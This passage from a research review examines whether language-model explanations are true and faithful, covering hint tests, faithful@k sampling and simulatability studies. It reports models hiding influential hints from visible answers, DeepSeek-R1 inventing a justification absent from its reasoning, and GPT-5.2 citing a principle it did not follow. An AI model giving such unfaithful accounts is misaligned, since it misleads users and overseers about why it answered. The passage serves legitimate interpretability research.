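| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |

Before checking the explanations for false facts, the researchers removed statements that gave away the answer. A wrong answer stated in an explanation therefore did not count as a false fact, so the link between false explanations and wrong answers is not true by construction, whereas on SYNTH it largely is.

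Hard questions could still produce both false facts and wrong answers. To control for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and faulty reasoning within the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy after faulty reasoning against its accuracy after clean reasoning and fitted a line. The slope was 0.86 on EntityQuestions and 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified, where a slope of 1 through the origin would mean no effect. They conclude that false facts make a wrong answer more likely even at equal difficulty. This evidence is weaker than the table's, because chance variation in the clean rates, some of which may rest on as few as ten samples, also lowers the slope. Much of the gap in the table probably comes from difficulty.

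They also simulated a version of answer rejection. Keeping only reasoning that stated at least one fact and no false ones raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified. These gains are far smaller than the 22.4-point gain on SYNTH. About half of the gain on EntityQuestions and two thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified came from dropping reasoning that stated no facts.

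In mathematics, flaws in a solution are strongly linked to wrong answers, but finding a flaw is a much less reliable sign that the answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of four open models look for defects in 1,920 solutions that Nvidia's nemotron-3-super wrote to problems from AIME 2026, a high school competition. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution with a right answer and 2.31 per solution with a wrong answer. It found at least one defect of above-neutral severity in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers.

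This is the opposite of the pattern on ADVHOTPOT. Flagged solutions were wrong only 42% of the time, while unflagged ones were right 99% of the time. Nobody checked the panel's verdicts against human labels. The panel may have flagged some sound reasoning, or noticed a wrong answer first and then looked for a defect.

The flags were still useful. When nemotron-3-super retried the flagged problems given only the locations of the suspect steps, its accuracy on them rose from 57.6% to 71.2%. Given a description of each defect and its severity, it reached 76.2%. No condition tested a retry without any of this information, so part of the first gain may come from the second attempt itself. The further 5 points come from the descriptions and severity ratings.

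*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides more careful labels. It covers 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, AI models labelled all of them in a structured debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

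All 83 wrong answers came with an error in the explanation, since sound reasoning from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion. Of the 107 explanations with an error, these 83 made up 78%. The other 24 came with right answers, and most of their errors were harmless. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not affect the conclusion. The other two were in the argument that supported the answer. In one of these, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but based its reasoning on the amplitude instead of the frequency.

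Excluding the 22 harmless errors, 83 of the remaining 85 flawed solutions had a wrong answer. This is close to the SYNTH result with reversed clauses, where an explanation contains only the two facts the answer depends on. However, the number of lucky right answers may be somewhat too low. Yeadon and colleagues point out that their labellers knew the reference answers, which could have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers.

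## Do explanations show how the model reached its answer?

Explanations often show only part of how the model reached its answer. When researchers add a hint that changes a model's answer, the model frequently leaves the hint out of its explanation. But explanations do help observers predict how a model will answer similar questions. Ye and Durrett didn't test either finding, and their results provide little evidence about them.

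### Truth and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what in fact led the model to its answer. Whether it is true to the text is a separate matter. Two imaginary models show the difference on the SYNTH question "Who calls a governor?", where the right answer is Matthew:

- One model misreads the passage, takes Nicholas the musician for a governor and therefore answers "Tiffany". It explains that Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas. The explanation is false but faithful.
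- The other model guesses "Matthew" and then cites the correct facts, that Richard is a governor and Matthew calls Richard. The explanation is true, and the answer follows from it, but it is unfaithful.

The Tiffany explanation came from text-davinci-001, and its wording alone doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have misread the passage. Or it may have matched the verb "calls", ignored the profession, and then written "Nicholas is a governor" because every solved example in the prompt had a clause of that form. In the second case, the explanation is both false and unfaithful.

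The order of explanation and answer also isn't enough to tell whether the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. An explanation written after the answer (P-E) can still describe its causes correctly, while one written before the answer (E-P) can leave out something important.

In their discussion, Ye and Durrett write that a model's internal "reasoning" does not always align with its explanations, and they cite their consistency results as evidence. An answer that contradicts its explanation is some evidence of a mismatch. The model gave the right birth dates for Atzerodt and Johnson but did not answer "Johnson", as those dates imply it should have. Something else probably influenced the answer, but the model may also have used the dates and mixed up which of them makes a person older.

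The evidence from SYNTH is weaker. If the model answered "Megan" because "Adam is a governor and Megan supervises Adam", the program would mark the explanation as inconsistent for using the wrong verb. But the explanation could still be faithful if the model used only the profession to choose its answer.

A false explanation is not by itself evidence that the model reached its answer some other way, since the false belief may have produced the answer. To find out what led a model to an answer, researchers have to change the input and see how the output changes.

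### The hint test

The most common way to do this is to add a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a cue that favors another option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to C. Nothing else in the prompt is different, so the cue probably caused the change.
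4. Check whether the model mentions the cue as a reason for its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers, and the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

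Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six types of hint and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. Three automatic methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about a professor's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance.

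Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning they write before answering and the answer that the user sees. In a companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint. The 10,506 cases in which a model had given the hint's wrong answer divided like this:

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4 |
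| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4 |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8 |

One hint claimed that someone had obtained the answer, B, through unauthorized access to the answer key. GPT-OSS-120B discussed this in its reasoning and then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the unauthorized access in both its reasoning and its visible answer. The share of cases with keywords in the reasoning but not in the visible answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

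The 55.4% needs careful reading because not every case involves an unfaithful explanation. Young examined more than 60 cases closely, and the most common pattern in the models with the largest gaps was a bare letter like GPT-OSS-120B's. Such an answer leaves the user unaware of the hint, but it gives no explanation that could be unfaithful. Some other cases were much worse. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, while the hint pointed to another, that diabetic patients are less prone to mineral deposits on catheters. The visible answer supported the hinted option with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

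The 11.8% is also uncertain. Young counted a case whenever the answer matched the hint's wrong option, so in some cases the model might have made the same mistake without the hint. The error can also run the other way, because a keyword can appear without being offered as a reason. For hints about a professor's opinion, only 2.4% of cases had no keyword in either text, but an AI judge that read the reasoning for *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged the hint's influence 53.9% of the time.

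### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

A model's answer depends on a huge number of calculations, and no short text can report them all. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, therefore object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model could use both the professor's opinion and its knowledge of the subject to reach an answer, but mention only its knowledge in the explanation.

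They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In roughly 80% or more of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, the model did not acknowledge it. They then asked whether the models ever would. For each question they sampled 128 explanations, kept the n explanations that ended in the hinted answer, and counted the c that acknowledged the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k explanations drawn from these n acknowledges the hint:

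faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model never mentions the hint, faithful@k is zero for every k. With the professor hint, faithful@k rose to nearly 90% for gemma-3-4b at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. It hardly rose for two subtler hints, one that put the answer in the question's metadata and one that marked it with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, and the difference between hints as a sign that the measure can distinguish incompleteness from real unfaithfulness.

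A user normally sees one explanation rather than 16. When gemma-3-4b wrote one explanation per question on one of the three question sets, it acknowledged the professor in 17% of its explanations and the metadata in 0.4%, so the 90% is not the share of explanations that mentioned the professor. If each new explanation independently had the same chance, 16 tries would produce at least one acknowledgment of the professor 95% of the time and of the metadata 7% of the time. These figures are close to the observed pattern, so the difference between the hints may only reflect how often the model mentions each one.

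The AI judge that looked for acknowledgments was also poor. On 100 explanations that people had labelled, it found 31% of the real acknowledgments, and only 36% of those it reported were real. It reported an acknowledgment in about 11% of the explanations that had none. At that rate, it would make at least one false report in a set of 16 such explanations more than 80% of the time. The flat results for the other two hints show that the judge can't have made false reports this often for every hint, but it may have done so for the professor hint.

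Their second line of evidence doesn't depend on repeated sampling. It asks whether reasoning that never names the hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer. They measured two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

- For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written without it.
- For the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but substituted the reasoning that the model had written with it.

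With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. So the reasoning was often part of how the hint changed the answer, not just a justification added afterwards.

This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the model's answer. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because a misleading argument can also affect the answer. If a model invents facts in favor of C because a professor prefers C, those facts may well make the model more likely to answer C, but the reader still won't learn of the professor's preference.

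Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of the tests on two larger models, and the results were less uniform. Llama-3.3-70B behaved much like the smaller models. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, acknowledgments became more likely with more samples for all three hints. However, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

Their main point holds despite these problems. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer. Even so, leaving out the factor that changed the answer is a serious fault for anyone relying on the explanation, whichever term is used for it.

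### Can explanations help predict what a model will do?

The hint test also works only when hints change the model's answers, which happens less often with newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, as they should if they reveal how the model decides.

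Suppose a model predicts heart disease in one patient and explains why. An observer sees that patient's details and the model's answer, and has to predict what the model will answer for a second patient who differs only in age. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If age affected the first answer, a faithful explanation should make the model's answer for the second patient easier to predict.

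Mayne and colleagues score the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, the score is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 25%, because the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. A rise from 80% to 90% would score 50%, because it removes half of the errors. A score below zero means that the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

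They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six contained records about people, such as patients or employees, and the seventh contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group or another. In the datasets of records, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five language models served as observers, four of which were also among the 18. Average results for some of the 18 models were, in percent:

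| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

Of the 18 models, Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest score and Gemma 3 4B the highest. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better. Random variation in the models' answers limits the possible score, but it does not explain most of the shortfall. Qwen 3 32B scored 35.6%, while an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

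A positive score doesn't prove that the explanations describe the model's own reasons, because any sensible explanation might help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The original explanations did better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The substitutes produced about 90% of the gain, so only a small part of it requires a model's own explanation. Models may often decide on similar grounds, in which case a substitute can be roughly faithful too.

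The averages also hide large differences between topics. Explanations achieved 42.8% of the possible gain on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma 3 models scored below zero. For the ten models with published figures, all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations.

GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations. In the first dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight, and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Observers who believed the explanation expected it to continue straight again.

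Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the models' full reasoning. The explanations were better for prediction, although Young found hints mentioned far more often in the reasoning. The reasoning may contain more of what influenced an answer without showing which parts mattered most.

### What a check against the text can and can't catch

GPT-5.2's explanation would have passed a check for truth and consistency, because the numbers were equal, continuing straight avoids active measures, and the choice followed from the principle. The fault appeared only when researchers changed the question. A model that guesses "Matthew" and then cites the right facts would also pass this check, but a faithfulness test could reveal the guess.

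It is just as possible for an explanation to reflect the model's reasoning but misstate the passage. If a model mistakes Nicholas for a governor, its explanation may help an observer predict its answers, including the wrong ones. A hint test would not detect the mistake, because there was no hint for the explanation to omit. Someone who compares the explanation with the passage will see the mistake at once.

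Of these methods, only checking the text works on a single explanation without access to the model. The hint and prediction tests require researchers to run the model on altered questions, and they mainly yield rates over many cases. Checking the text can sometimes also catch the effects of a hidden influence. In some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model added false statements after seeing a hint. In another, it stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear. Such errors would give a careful reader a reason to distrust the answer, though they wouldn't reveal the hint.
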